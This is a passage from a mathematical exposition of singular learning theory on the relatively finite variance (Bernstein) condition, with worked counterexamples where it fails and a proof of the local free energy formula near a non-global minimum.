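and p/p* is exp(−f). Hence E[exp(−f)] ≤ 1, and for bounded f the condition follows with the same constant B as before.

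A mixture of ten fixed densities in which only the weights vary is convex in this sense. The condition holds as long as f is bounded, as it is when the densities differ from one another by at most a fixed factor. This is true even if two of the ten densities are identical, which makes the model singular, and the truth lies outside the model.

The set of densities has to be convex, and a convex parameter set is not enough. Neural network models generally do not have a convex set of densities. With Gaussian noise, each network's density has one peak at any given input, but the average of two networks' densities has two peaks at inputs where their outputs are far enough apart.

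The inequality fails for the bump network. For regression with Gaussian noise, E[exp(−f)] is the average over inputs of exp(rΔ), where r(s) is the true curve minus the network's curve at w*. Take w* at the tall bump and w at the short one. Near s = 10, r and Δ both equal the height of the short bump, so rΔ is positive. Elsewhere rΔ is nearly zero. The average therefore exceeds 1, and a mixture of the two densities predicts better than the tall bump alone. The tall bump is still a regular optimum and satisfies the condition, so convexity is sufficient for it but not necessary.

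Van Erven and colleagues interpret the requirement as convexity on the side facing the truth, so the whole set need not be convex. This means that no mixture of the model's densities may predict better than the best single density.

### From "renormalizable" to "relatively finite variance"

Watanabe's 2010 paper on learning curves has the condition in a different form. It calls a truth and a model renormalizable if there are constants A > 0 and ε > 0 such that

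L(w) − L(w*) ≥ A · D(p*‖p_w) whenever D(p*‖p_w) ≤ ε.

The divergence D(p*‖p_w) measures how far the model's distribution is from the best one, so the loss must rise at least in proportion to it. For a realizable truth, the gap and the divergence are equal, so A = 1 works. For a regular truth, the divergence is at most quadratic in w − w* and the gap is at least quadratic. The name "renormalizable" comes from physics, where it sometimes describes a system that reveals a universal law when rescaled.

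The inequality between moments appeared the same year. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, assumes E[f] ≥ c E[f²] for small gaps. He notes that when the truth is both singular and unrealizable, the assumption holds in some cases but not in others, and he refers to the renormalizable paper for such truths. In 2012 the assumption was the last of his four "Fundamental Conditions" and still had no name. Yano and colleagues take the name "relatively finite variance" from a later textbook by Watanabe. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, Watanabe (2024) describes the condition as requiring the average of the random Hamiltonian, the physicists' name for the sample's total log loss, to bound its variance.

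The two forms are not identical. To get from the divergence to a second moment, the 2010 paper applies the function t + exp(−t) − 1 under p*, the best density in the model, and obtains

L(w) − L(w*) ≥ AB ∫ p*(x) f(x, w)² dx.

But the data come from q, so the noise in the training loss depends on the second moment under q. If f is bounded and the ratio q/p* stays between two positive constants, the second moments under q and p* are each at most a constant times the other, and the two conditions are equivalent near the optimum.

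Gaussian regression does not meet this requirement, because q/p* is unbounded wherever the network's curve misses the true one. The conditions agree there anyway if the misfit r and the change Δ are bounded. The ratio is now f = ½Δ² − (z + r)Δ, so

D(p*‖p_w) = ½E[Δ²], E[f²] = E[Δ²] + E[Δ²(½Δ − r)²].

If |½Δ − r| is at most R, the second moment lies between E[Δ²] and (1 + R²)E[Δ²]. Both conditions then hold exactly when the loss gap is at least a positive constant times the mean squared change in the network's output. The model with outputs (w, w²) satisfies this when the true outputs are (0, 0) but not when they are (0, ½), where the gap is ½w⁴ and the squared change is w² + w⁴.

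To apply this test we need the population loss near w*, but in practice we only have samples. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on real data.

The conditions can disagree if the model gives probability to outcomes that never occur. Suppose a four-sided die lands only on 1 and 2, with equal probability. The model gives each of these faces probability 3/10 and splits the remaining 2/5 between faces 3 and 4, with w controlling the split. Changing w changes the model's distribution but not the loss on any actual throw, so f is always zero under q and the moment inequality holds trivially. The divergence D(p*‖p_w) is positive while the gap is zero, so the pair is not renormalizable. *From Global to Local* assumes that every density in the model has the same support as q, which excludes such cases.

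If q and p* have the same support, the 2010 form also implies the later one under Watanabe's analyticity assumptions, even if q/p* is unbounded. His proof uses the second moment under p* only to show that f contains the factor u^k. If this holds for almost every x under p*, it also holds for almost every x under q. The second moment under q is then at most a constant times u^(2k), and u^(2k) is the loss gap.

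### The Bernstein condition

Statistical learning theorists use the same inequality to study how quickly a learning algorithm approaches the best predictor in its model. Van Erven and colleagues attribute the general form, the Bernstein condition, to Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson. For an exponent β between 0 and 1 and a constant B, it requires

E[(ℓ_w − ℓ_*)²] ≤ B (E[ℓ_w − ℓ_*])^β

for every predictor in the model, where ℓ_w is the loss of the predictor w on one example and ℓ_* is the loss of the best predictor. If the loss is −log p(x|w), the difference ℓ_w − ℓ_* is exactly f. Relatively finite variance is therefore the Bernstein condition for log loss with β = 1 and B = 1/c.

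The exponent β determines the rate of learning. If the variance is about K^β at parameters with gap K, the noise in the average loss is about √(K^β/n). The noise equals the gap when K = n^(−1/(2−β)), and below that level we cannot reliably tell a parameter from the best one using the sample. With a million samples, this level is 10⁻⁶ for β = 1 and 10⁻⁴ for β = 1/2, and it approaches 10⁻³ as β goes to zero. For bounded losses and models that are not too large, van Erven and colleagues obtain these rates, up to logarithmic factors, for the predictor with the lowest training loss. They call 1/n, the rate for β = 1, a fast rate.

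Their coin-guessing example shows how the constant c can shrink. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + δ, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1. Guessing tails instead of heads increases the average loss by 2δ, but on any single toss the two losses differ by 1. The second moment of the difference is therefore 1, and the best constant is c = 2δ, which goes to zero as the coin becomes fairer. At δ = 0 the guesses are equally good but not identical, and the condition fails for the same reason as with two equally tall bumps.

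For bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues prove that the Bernstein condition with β = 1 is equivalent to what they call the central condition: for some η > 0,

E[exp(−ηf)] ≤ 1 for every w.

This is the inequality from the convex case with f replaced by ηf. The earlier proof, with the same replacement, gives one direction. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* contains a short argument for the other direction.

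The proof in that 2016 paper starts from the bound exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x², which holds for x up to about 1.79. Setting x = −ηf and using E[f²] ≤ E[f]/c gives

E[exp(−ηf)] ≤ 1 − ηE[f] + η²E[f²] ≤ 1 − ηE[f](1 − η/c).

The right-hand side is at most 1 when η ≤ c, and a small enough η also keeps −ηf below 1.79. In the comparison of the tall and short bumps, E[exp(−f)] exceeded 1, but a small η brings E[exp(−ηf)] below 1.

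The equivalence can fail for unbounded losses, and van Erven and colleagues give an example in each direction. The normal model with means on the whole real line satisfies the central condition with η = 1 but not the Bernstein condition. For the reverse case, they keep the mean between −1 and 1 and use heavy-tailed data with a finite fourth moment and a density that falls off no faster than z⁻⁶. The second moment of f is then at most a constant times the gap, while E[exp(−ηf)] is infinite for every η > 0 and every mean other than the best one. Such data satisfy the moment inequality, but Watanabe's 2012 theorem does not cover them because it also requires f to have a finite sixth moment, which is infinite here.

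## How the condition fails when the truth is out of reach

When the truth is both unrealizable and singular, the relatively finite variance condition can fail because the loss is nearly flat in a direction that still changes the model's distribution, or because several different distributions have the same lowest loss. Either way, sampling noise adds a term to the free energy that grows much faster than log n.

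### A flat direction that still changes the distribution

The standard counterexample comes from Watanabe's 2010 paper on learning curves. The data are points (x, y) in the plane with a standard normal distribution centered at the origin. The model is a normal distribution of the same shape, but its mean has to lie on the curve

μ(a) = (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

The curve does not pass through the origin, so the truth is unrealizable. For normal distributions with unit variance, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means. Here the squared distance is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = a⁴ + 1, which is smallest at a = 0. The loss gap is therefore a⁴/2, and the learning coefficient is 1/4.

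The log density ratio is

f = a⁴/2 − ax − h(a)y, with h(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1 ≈ −a²/2.

Its mean is a⁴/2, but its second moment is about a², because the model's mean shifts sideways in proportion to a. The second moment is therefore about 2/a² times the mean of a⁴/2. This ratio is about 200 at a = 0.1 and 20,000 at a = 0.01, and it grows without bound as a approaches 0, so no constant c can satisfy the inequality near a = 0.

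Now add up f over the sample. Let ξ be the sum of the x-coordinates divided by √n, which has a standard normal distribution. Up to smaller terms,

n(L_n(a) − L_n(0)) ≈ na⁴/2 − √n aξ.

The right-hand side is lowest at a = (ξ/2)^(1/3) n^(−1/6), where the loss gap is about 0.198 |ξ|^(4/3) n^(−2/3). Averaged over samples, this gap is about 0.165 n^(−2/3). Watanabe's paper has the right rate, but its constant is about 2.5 times too large because it lacks a factor of 2^(−4/3). The rate is n^(−2/3), the Bernstein rate for exponent 1/2, instead of the fast rate 1/n because the variance of f is about √(2K) at parameters with loss gap K.

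The estimate of a also has an unusual distribution. It is the cube root of a normal variable, up to scale. The density of such a cube root is zero at the origin, so the estimate is least likely to fall very close to the best parameter. Statisticians call this behaviour smeariness when it occurs in averages on curved spaces. Nakabayashi (2026), in *Gaussian Fluctuations of the Gradient of the Fréchet Function and Nonstandard Asymptotics*, proves that the gradient of the population loss at the estimated average has normal fluctuations of size 1/√n even if the Hessian is singular. In Watanabe's example this gradient is 2a³, so solving for a gives a cube root and the rate n^(−1/6). Nakabayashi also cites means on spheres that converge at this rate.

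The Bayesian forecast averages the model's densities over the posterior, and here it has a lower average loss than any single parameter. Its average loss is about 0.165 n^(−2/3) below the loss at a = 0, by Watanabe's formula with the constant corrected. The forecast does better because the posterior is spread along a short arc of the curve, and the average of points on an arc lies on its inner side, closer to the origin.

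### The truth at the centre of curvature

The true mean is at the origin, so every point on the unit circle around the origin is equally far from it. The model's curve touches this circle at (0, 1), where its centre of curvature is the origin. Near that point, the curve follows the circle so closely that its distance from the origin grows only at fourth order.

More generally, suppose the true mean is at distance ρ from the closest point on the curve, and the curve bends toward the truth there with radius of curvature R. After a step of length s along the curve, the mean has moved s sideways and about s²/(2R) toward the truth. The squared distance to the truth is then

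s² + (ρ − s²/(2R))² ≈ ρ² + s²(1 − ρ/R),

so the loss gap is about ½s²(1 − ρ/R). The second moment of f is about s², whatever ρ is. The ratio of the gap to the second moment therefore tends to

½(1 − ρ/R).

If the truth is on the curve, ρ = 0 and the ratio is 1/2, as for any realizable truth. The ratio falls as the truth moves toward the centre of curvature and reaches zero there. If the curve bends away from the truth, the minus sign becomes a plus and the ratio exceeds 1/2. The model with outputs (w, w²) and true outputs (0, ½) has the same geometry, with the truth at the centre of curvature, since the parabola has radius of curvature ½ at its lowest point.

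A near miss can look much the same as this exact coincidence at a realistic sample size. If the true mean in Watanabe's example moves from the origin to (0, δ), with δ small and positive, the loss gap becomes about δa²/2 + a⁴/2. The minimum at a = 0 is then regular and the condition holds, but only with c below about δ/2. The quadratic term controls the estimate only when δ is much larger than n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million samples. Even at δ = 0.05, fitting the noise lowers n times the training loss by about 10ξ², which for ξ = 1 is more than the penalty ½ log n = 6.9. This amount does not grow with n, so the free energy formula is correct, but its bounded remainder can be larger than its logarithmic term.

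If δ is negative, the true mean lies beyond the centre of curvature. The loss along the curve then has a local maximum at a = 0 and two minima near a = ±√(|δ|/2). These minima have the same loss but represent different distributions.

The population loss alone does not determine whether the condition holds. Take a one-dimensional normal model with variance one and mean θ², and let the true mean be zero. The loss gap is θ⁴/2, as in Watanabe's example, and the learning coefficient is again 1/4. But here f = θ⁴/2 − θ²x, so the second moment is about θ⁴, twice the gap, and the condition holds. In this model the distribution changes slowly wherever the loss does, whereas in Watanabe's example only the loss changes slowly.

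### A non-global minimum with the wrong free energy

Watanabe's minimum is global, but the same construction works for a local minimum that is not. The polynomial P(θ) = θ⁶/6 − 3θ⁵/5 + θ⁴/2 has a non-global minimum at θ = 0 with coefficient 1/4 and a global minimum at θ = 2 with coefficient 1/2. The data are again standard normal in the plane, and the model's mean has angle θ and radius √(2 + 2P(θ)), with θ between −1 and 3. Half the squared radius is 1 + P(θ), so the population loss is P(θ) plus a constant.

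Near θ = 0 the radius is almost constant at √2, so the mean moves along a circle around the truth. The loss gap is about θ⁴/2 and the second moment of f is about 2θ². Their ratio, θ²/4, goes to zero, so the condition fails in every ball around θ = 0.

To see what happens to the free energy, let B be the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and define the local free energy as

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B φ(θ) exp(−nL_n(θ)) dθ,

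with a smooth positive prior φ. If the usual formula held, F_n(B) would be nL_n(0) + ¼ log n plus a bounded remainder.

Let ξ now be the sum of the second coordinates of the data divided by √n. To leading order,

n(L_n(θ) − L_n(0)) ≈ nθ⁴/2 − √(2n) θξ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2nθ³ = √(2n) ξ, so the lowest point is at

θ_n = (ξ/√2)^(1/3) n^(−1/6).

At this point the noise term equals −2nθ_n⁴, and adding the loss term leaves −(3/2)nθ_n⁴. Substituting θ_n gives

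−(3/2) · 2^(−2/3) |ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3) ≈ −0.945 |ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3).

The integral is largest near θ_n, so the local free energy contains this term:

F_n(B) = nL_n(0) − 0.945 |ξ|^(4/3) n^(1/3) + O_p(n^(1/6)).

For n = 10⁶ and ξ = 1, the new term is about −95, while ¼ log n is 3.5. Even the next corrections, of order n^(1/6), eventually grow larger than the logarithm.

The logarithm reappears if we measure from the lowest training loss in B instead of the training loss at θ = 0. Let θ̂ be the parameter where it occurs. Near θ̂ the second derivative of nL_n is about 6nθ̂², which grows like n^(2/3). The posterior is therefore close to a Gaussian with a width of order n^(−1/3), much less than its distance from zero, and the Laplace approximation applies. It contributes half the logarithm of the second derivative, so

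F_n(B) = nL_n(θ̂) + ⅓ log n + O_p(1).

The coefficient is 1/3, not the 1/4 that the volume law gives. The volume law is still correct, but it describes a region where the local posterior has almost no mass. With a million samples, that region, where the loss gap is below 1/n, runs from −0.038 to 0.038. When ξ = 1, the local posterior is centered near 0.09 and has a standard deviation of about 0.005.

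The same failure appears in the resolution of singularities. The usual proof requires the noise to contain the factor u^k, which is proportional to θ² here, but the noise has only a factor of θ. Elliott and colleagues keep the part of the noise that lacks the factor u^k as a separate term, ω_n, and don't expect it to drop out in general.

The condition does hold at the global minimum θ = 2. The gap is about 4(θ − 2)² and the squared radius is 2 + 2P(2) = 14/15, so the second moment is about (14/15)(θ − 2)². The ratio tends to 30/7, about 4.3, which exceeds 1/2 because the curve bends away from the truth there. The gap is positive everywhere else, so by compactness the inequality holds on the whole interval from −1 to 3 with a smaller constant. Watanabe's theorem therefore gives the free energy of the full model as nL_n(2) + ½ log n plus a bounded remainder.

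So the global condition does not imply the local one. The global condition compares each distribution with the one at θ = 2, which gives parameters near θ = 0 a loss gap of about 8/15, easily large enough to bound the variance. When the local condition compares the same parameters with θ = 0, the gap is only θ⁴/2.

The local condition can still fail when the truth is realizable. We can write P(θ) + 8/15 = (θ − 2)²Q(θ), where Q is positive on the interval, and change the radius to (θ − 2)√(2Q(θ)), where a negative radius means the opposite direction. The curve now passes through the origin at θ = 2, so the model can reproduce the truth exactly, and the loss is still P plus a constant. At θ = 0 the mean still moves at a nonzero speed while the gap is θ⁴/2, so the condition fails as before.

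### Different distributions with the same loss

When two different distributions tie for the lowest loss, sampling noise decides which of them fits the data better. Coin tossing shows how strong this effect is. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, take a fair coin and compare two wrong models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. Both have the same population loss. If x of the n tosses are heads, the posterior odds of the first model against the second are

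(0.4/0.6)^(2x−n).

The exponent has mean zero but a standard deviation of √n, so the odds are usually extreme in a large sample. The posterior probability of the first model lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in about 27% of samples of a thousand tosses, but in only 0.9% of samples of a million. In the limit, this probability is 0 in half of the samples and 1 in the rest, although the data contain no real evidence for either model.

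Yang and Zhu find that this depends on whether the models' best distributions differ, not on whether the models are right. If two wrong models have the same best distribution, the posterior probability still varies between samples but does not collapse to 0 or 1. This matches the role of essential uniqueness in singular learning theory.

Nagayasu and Watanabe worked out what ties do to the free energy of a singular model in their 2020 paper. Nagayasu (2024), in *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network*, gives a later version of the result. It assumes a compact parameter set and a density that depends continuously on the parameter, and replaces relatively finite variance by two weaker assumptions:

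- There is a constant c > 0 such that every parameter w satisfies E[f] ≥ c E[f²] relative to at least one optimal parameter. The original condition requires this relative to all of them.
- The optimal parameters split into disjoint groups. All parameters in a group give the same distribution, and different groups give different distributions.

In the coin example each group is a single model. In a network, a group might be a whole line of weights that compute the same function. Under these assumptions the theorem gives the averages over samples as

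E[F_n] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1),

E[G_n] = L(w₀) − μ/(2√n) + o(1/√n),

where w₀ is any optimal parameter and G_n is the expected loss of the Bayesian forecast on a new example. Here μ is a constant that is never negative, and λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the groups' learning coefficients and multiplicities. Nagayasu states the theorem for groups numbered by natural numbers but proves it for finitely many.

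The proof divides the parameter set into one region around each group. Within its own region, each group satisfies the original condition, so the integral over region i is about

exp(−nL_n(w₀ᵢ)) n^(−λᵢ) (log n)^(mᵢ−1),

where w₀ᵢ is an optimal parameter in that region. The optimal parameters have the same population loss, but n times their training losses differ by amounts of order √n. The largest integral is then far larger than the others, and it alone determines the free energy up to a bounded term. The training losses at the optimal parameters, centered and rescaled, approach a set of jointly normal variables. The best-fitting group corresponds to the largest of these variables after a change of sign, and μ is the mean of that maximum. In λ̂, the weight of each group's coefficient is the probability that its group fits best.

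For two tied distributions,

μ = √(V/(2π)),

where V is the variance of the difference between their log densities on one example. For the two coin models this difference is ±log 1.5 on every toss, so μ is about 0.16. With a thousand tosses, the average free energy is lower by about 5 because of the fluctuation term.

The formula for E[G_n] follows from the one for E[F_n], because the forecast's average loss on the next example is the average increase in free energy when the sample grows by one. As n increases by one, −μ√n changes by about −μ/(2√n). This correction is negative, so the forecast is on average better than any of the tied distributions, but this advantage shrinks as the sample grows, so more data make the forecast worse on average.

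Nagayasu attributes the lower loss to the posterior concentrating on the optimal distribution closest to the sample. This explains the lower free energy, but it can't by itself improve predictions on new data, for which the tied distributions are equally good. The improvement comes from samples in which the posterior has not yet concentrated on one distribution. In the coin example, a posterior split evenly between the two models gives heads a probability of ½, which is exactly right, and its loss is about 0.02 lower than either model's. Samples with a nearly even split become rarer in proportion to 1/√n, and averaging the gain over them gives 0.081/√n, the same as μ/(2√n).

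Nagayasu tested both formulas. The test of the free energy formula used a true regression curve that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. The model was a single sigmoid, which can only rise or only fall. A rising sigmoid that fits the left side of the curve and a falling one that fits the right side have the same loss. For samples of 100 to 600 points, with at least 10,000 repetitions for each size, the average free energy followed the formula up to a bounded difference.

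The second experiment fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to two-dimensional data from a symmetric mixture of four. Rotating the best fit by 90 degrees gives a different distribution with the same loss. The average loss of the forecast rose from 2.569 with 100 samples to 2.586 with 500, as the theorem predicts. But the evidence is weak, because each average has a standard error of about 0.01, which makes the rise only slightly larger than its own standard error.

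Exact ties usually require a symmetry, but near ties have similar effects until the sample is large enough to distinguish the losses. Yang and Zhu also compare models with a 42% and a 60% chance of heads. The first is closer to the fair coin, so the posterior eventually favors it, but in 14.8% of samples of a thousand tosses the second has a posterior probability above 0.99. For learning by minimizing the training loss, *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm* (2011) uses near ties to construct hard problems. It starts with a target that has several best predictors and changes the target slightly, so that one predictor becomes better by an amount of order 1/√n. The sample often fails to identify the better predictor, so the average excess loss is also of order 1/√n.

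A model with infinitely many parameters can do even worse. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result by Peter Grünwald and John Langford in which the model contains so many bad distributions that one of them always fits the sample well. The posterior then puts most of its mass on a bad distribution forever, although which one keeps changing.

### Ties inside every small ball

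Shrinking the ball removes only some ties. Suppose the true curve for the bump network has a tall bump midway between two equal short ones, all far apart, and the inputs are placed symmetrically about the tall bump. Fitting either short bump gives a non-global minimum, and the two minima have equal loss. A ball that contains both minima contains two different distributions that tie. A small ball around one minimum excludes the other, and the condition holds there because the minimum is regular.

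A continuous family of tied distributions is harder to avoid. Suppose the model's mean can be any point on a circle in the plane centered on the true mean. Every parameter is then optimal, and each gives a different distribution. Nagayasu's proof for finitely many groups does not apply, but we can calculate the free energy directly. The training loss is lowest where the circle is closest to the sample mean, and the noise contributes a term of order √n there. The second derivative of nL_n at that point is also of order √n, so the Laplace approximation adds ¼ log n to the free energy, even though the expected loss is constant and its volume exponent is therefore zero.

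The circle is the limiting case of a flat direction. If the mean moves at a nonzero speed and the loss gap is proportional to θ^(2k), the calculation for P carries over with θ⁴ replaced by θ^(2k):

| Loss gap | Volume exponent λ | Size of the noise term | Coefficient of log n, measured from the lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ² | 1/2 | bounded | 1/2 |
| θ⁴ | 1/4 | n^(1/3) | 1/3 |
| θ⁶ | 1/6 | n^(2/5) | 3/10 |
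| zero everywhere | 0 | n^(1/2) | 1/4 |

The volume exponent matches the coefficient of log n only in the first row. Nagayasu predicts that √n is the largest order for the free energy. Under the usual regularity assumptions, the order cannot be larger, because the total noise on a compact parameter set is at most of order √n.

Continuous ties can also occur at a non-global minimum. Suppose the model has two parameters, s and θ, and its mean has radius √(2 + 2P(s)) and angle θ. The loss is P(s) plus a constant, so every point with s = 0 is a non-global minimum with coefficient 1/4. Any ball around (0, 0) contains an arc of different distributions with the same loss, and the sample loss is usually lowest at one end of that arc. For a small radius r, the local free energy differs from nL_n(0, 0) by about −√(2n) r|ξ|. With a million samples and ξ = 1, that is −141 for r = 0.1 and −71 for r =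 0.05. The leading correction therefore depends on the size of the ball, even though the learning coefficient is 1/4 for both.

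## The local condition and the free energy formula near one minimum

A non-global minimum w* is a global minimum of the model restricted to a small enough ball B around w*. Watanabe's theorem on global minima then gives the free energy near w*, if the restricted model satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

### Restricting the model to a ball

The smaller model has the same densities p(x|w) and the same truth q, but a different parameter set and prior. If the original prior gives B probability Φ, Lau and colleagues divide it by Φ to get a prior on B. This adds log Φ, which does not depend on n, to the free energy F_n(B). The theorem also needs a compact parameter set whose boundary is defined by analytic functions. A ball of radius r around w* qualifies because it is the set where r² − |w − w*|² ≥ 0.

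Since w* is not a global minimum, no parameter in B gives the true density, so the variance condition does not follow from realizability. The condition still holds in a small ball around w* if the Hessian there is positive definite, but if w* is degenerate, the condition has to be proved separately.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Lau and colleagues make three assumptions about w* and B:

- L(w*) ≤ L(w) for every w in B.
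- λ(w*) ≤ λ(w) for every w in B with L(w) = L(w*).
- The restricted model has relatively finite variance.

Written out, the variance condition requires a constant c > 0 such that

E[f(X, w)] ≥ c E[f(X, w)²] for every w in B,

where f compares w with w*, not with a global minimum. If the condition holds in one ball, it holds in every smaller ball with the same c.

The assumption about λ holds automatically in a small ball, because the resolution charts around w* also cover every equally good parameter w nearby. So each candidate for the exponent at w is also a candidate at w*, and λ(w) cannot be lower than λ(w*).

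In a larger ball, the assumption about λ can hold even if another minimizer has a higher multiplicity than w*. Suppose the loss gap is w₁²w₂² and w* = (0, ½). Every minimizer in the ball of radius 1 around w* has λ = ½, so the assumption holds. But the multiplicity is 1 at w* and 2 at the origin, which is also in the ball, and the free energy formula for the ball uses the larger value. In a small enough ball, no minimizer with the same λ as w* has a higher multiplicity, because the candidates that attain the minimum at that minimizer also attain it at w*.

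Under these assumptions, for a fixed small ball B and growing n,

F_n(B) = n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The free energy of a ball around the short bump is n L_n(w*) + log n plus a bounded remainder, because λ = 1 and m = 1.

### Parameters that are clearly worse than w*

The proof starts by taking the factor exp(−n L_n(w*)) out of the integral. Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the loss gap and K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w*) its estimate from the sample. Then, without any approximation,

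F_n(B) = n L_n(w*) − log I_n, with I_n = ∫_B φ(w) exp(−n K_n(w)) dw.

The theorem now comes down to showing that I_n is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

Parameters with a large loss gap contribute almost nothing to I_n. Let η_n(w) = √n (K(w) − K_n(w)) be the rescaled sampling noise, and let ‖η_n‖ be its largest absolute value in the ball. Watanabe shows that ‖η_n‖ stays bounded in probability as n grows. Since

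n K_n(w) ≥ n K(w) − √n ‖η_n‖,

a parameter with K(w) ≥ n^(−r), for some fixed r below 1/2, has n K_n(w) of at least n^(1−r) − √n ‖η_n‖. The first term grows faster than the second, and all such parameters together contribute less than exp(−√n) to I_n once n is large. This is negligible compared with any power of n.

This step does not use the variance condition, but it leaves a range of smaller gaps uncovered. With a million samples, it covers gaps well above 0.001, but the volume that determines the learning coefficient lies at gaps near 0.000001. In between, √n ‖η_n‖ can be larger than n K(w), so the bound is uninformative. In the earlier example where the model's mean moves along a circle near θ = 0, the posterior concentrates in this range, at a gap of about 0.00003 for the same sample size and ξ = 1.

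### Dividing the noise by the square root of the gap

In this range, the noise has to shrink along with the gap. We compare the two using the resolution charts w = g(u), in which K(g(u)) = u^(2k). These charts exist at every local minimum of an analytic loss.

The natural measure of the noise is its size relative to √K, but this ratio is 0/0 at a minimizer. Watanabe treats this as one of the two basic mathematical difficulties of singular statistics.

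A normal model in the plane shows how new coordinates help. Let the model have mean (w₁, w₂) and the data be standard normal. Then K = ½(w₁² + w₂²), and the random part of f is −(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The random part divided by √K has a different limit for each direction from which w approaches zero. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns K into ½u₁²(1 + u₂²) and the random part into −u₁(x₁ + u₂x₂). For positive u₁, the factor u₁ cancels, so the ratio has a definite limit for each u₂, which specifies the direction.

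The variance condition guarantees this cancellation in general. In a chart, it gives

E[f(X, g(u))²] ≤ u^(2k)/c.

Fix every coordinate except u₁ and expand f in powers of u₁, with coefficients e₀(x), e₁(x) and so on. The root mean square of f is at most a constant times |u₁|^k₁. If k₁ is at least 1, letting u₁ go to zero shows that e₀ has mean square zero. Dividing f by u₁ and repeating the argument removes e₁, and this continues until every term below the power k₁ has gone. Doing the same for the other coordinates gives

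f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x, u),

where a is analytic in u. The mean of f is u^(2k), so the mean of a is u^k.

Conversely, if f has the factor u^k in every chart, then E[f²] = u^(2k) E[a²]. Since E[a²] is bounded on a compact chart, the variance condition follows. Near w*, the condition is therefore equivalent to f having this factor in every chart.

Averaging over the sample then gives the same standard form as at a global minimum:

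n K_n(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u), with ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ (u^k − a(X_i, u)).

At each u, the noise ξ_n(u) has mean zero. At a minimizer, its variance is E[a²], the limit of the ratio E[f²]/E[f]. Watanabe shows that this variance is 2 if the minimizer reproduces the truth. At a non-global minimum, the variance can be anything from 0 to 1/c. At the short bump, it is almost exactly 2, because the network's misfit is at the tall bump, where small changes to the short bump have almost no effect.

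The proof also needs ξ_n to converge as a random function over the whole chart, including the minimizers. Watanabe gets this by assuming that f is analytic in w and has a finite moment of order six or higher. The limit is a Gaussian process ξ, so the maximum of |ξ_n| stays bounded in probability. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) calls Watanabe's textbook argument for this convergence heuristic and notes that it requires the divided noise to have at least d/2 + 1 derivatives. Once f has the factor u^k, these derivatives exist by analyticity in u.

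### Counting the parameters near w*

Let t = n u^(2k). Where u^k is positive, the exponent in I_n is −t + √t ξ_n(u). Where u^k is negative, the noise term changes sign. Let M be the largest value of |ξ_n| over the charts. For every t,

√t M ≤ t/2 + M²/2.

So the noise can cancel at most half of the signal, apart from a constant. Elliott and colleagues use this inequality to compare posteriors with and without sampling noise. It bounds the contribution of the charts to I_n from both sides:

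e^(−M²/2) ∫ φ exp(−(3/2) n K) dw ≤ I_n ≤ e^(M²/2) ∫ φ exp(−(1/2) n K) dw.

The integrals on the left and right contain no sampling noise, so the geometry alone determines their size. By the volume law, the prior mass of parameters with a loss gap between s and s + ds is about C s^(λ−1) (−log s)^(m−1) ds for small s. Substituting s = t/n turns this into

C n^(−λ) t^(λ−1) (log n − log t)^(m−1) dt.

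Integrating against exp(−t) gives C Γ(λ) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) to leading order, where Γ is the gamma function. Replacing n by n/2 or 3n/2 changes only the constant. So I_n has order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and −log I_n gives the remaining terms of the theorem.

The gap u₁²u₂² on the unit square, with a uniform prior and no noise, shows where the factor log n comes from. The product s = u₁u₂ has density −log s, because a small product can come from a small u₁, a small u₂ or anything in between. The integral is then

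∫ exp(−n s²) (−log s) ds ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) log n.

With a million samples, the right-hand side is 0.0061 and the exact integral is 0.0070. The difference is still noticeable because the approximation improves only at the rate 1/log n.

The two-sided bound shows that the remainder in the free energy formula stays bounded. Watanabe proves more: the remainder converges in distribution. After we divide I_n by n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), its limit is an average over the most degenerate minimizers in B of

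∫₀^∞ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(u)) dt,

again with the sign of ξ reversed where u^k is negative. The limit is random because the noise does not disappear at t near 1, however large n is.

### Where the argument stops without the condition

Without the variance condition, we can still discard the parameters with large gaps and resolve the singularity of the loss. We cannot divide f by u^k. In the circle example, t is nθ⁴/2 and the noise term is √(2n) θξ. For positive θ, the exponent becomes

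−t + 2^(3/4) n^(1/4) t^(1/4) ξ.

The sample size n no longer cancels. With n = 10⁶ and ξ = 1, the noise term is about 53 at t = 1. No bound of the form t/2 plus a constant can hold for all n, so the two-sided estimate of I_n fails too.

A different model with the same population loss satisfies the condition. Let the data be standard normal on a line, and let the model be normal with variance one and mean

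μ(θ) = √(2 + 2P(θ)), with θ between −1 and 3.

The loss is again P(θ) plus a constant, so θ = 0 is still a non-global minimum with coefficient 1/4. Here the mean moves directly toward or away from the truth, rather than around it. Near θ = 0 the mean changes by about P(θ)/√2, so the second moment of f is about (3/2)P(θ)². This is much smaller than the gap P(θ), so the condition holds.

With ξ now the sum of the data divided by √n, the exponent is close to −t(1 − ξ/√(2n)). For n = 10⁶ and ξ = 1, the noise at t = 1 is only 0.0007. The integral gives

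F_n(B) = n L_n(0) + ¼ log n − log(2.16 φ(0)) + o_p(1).

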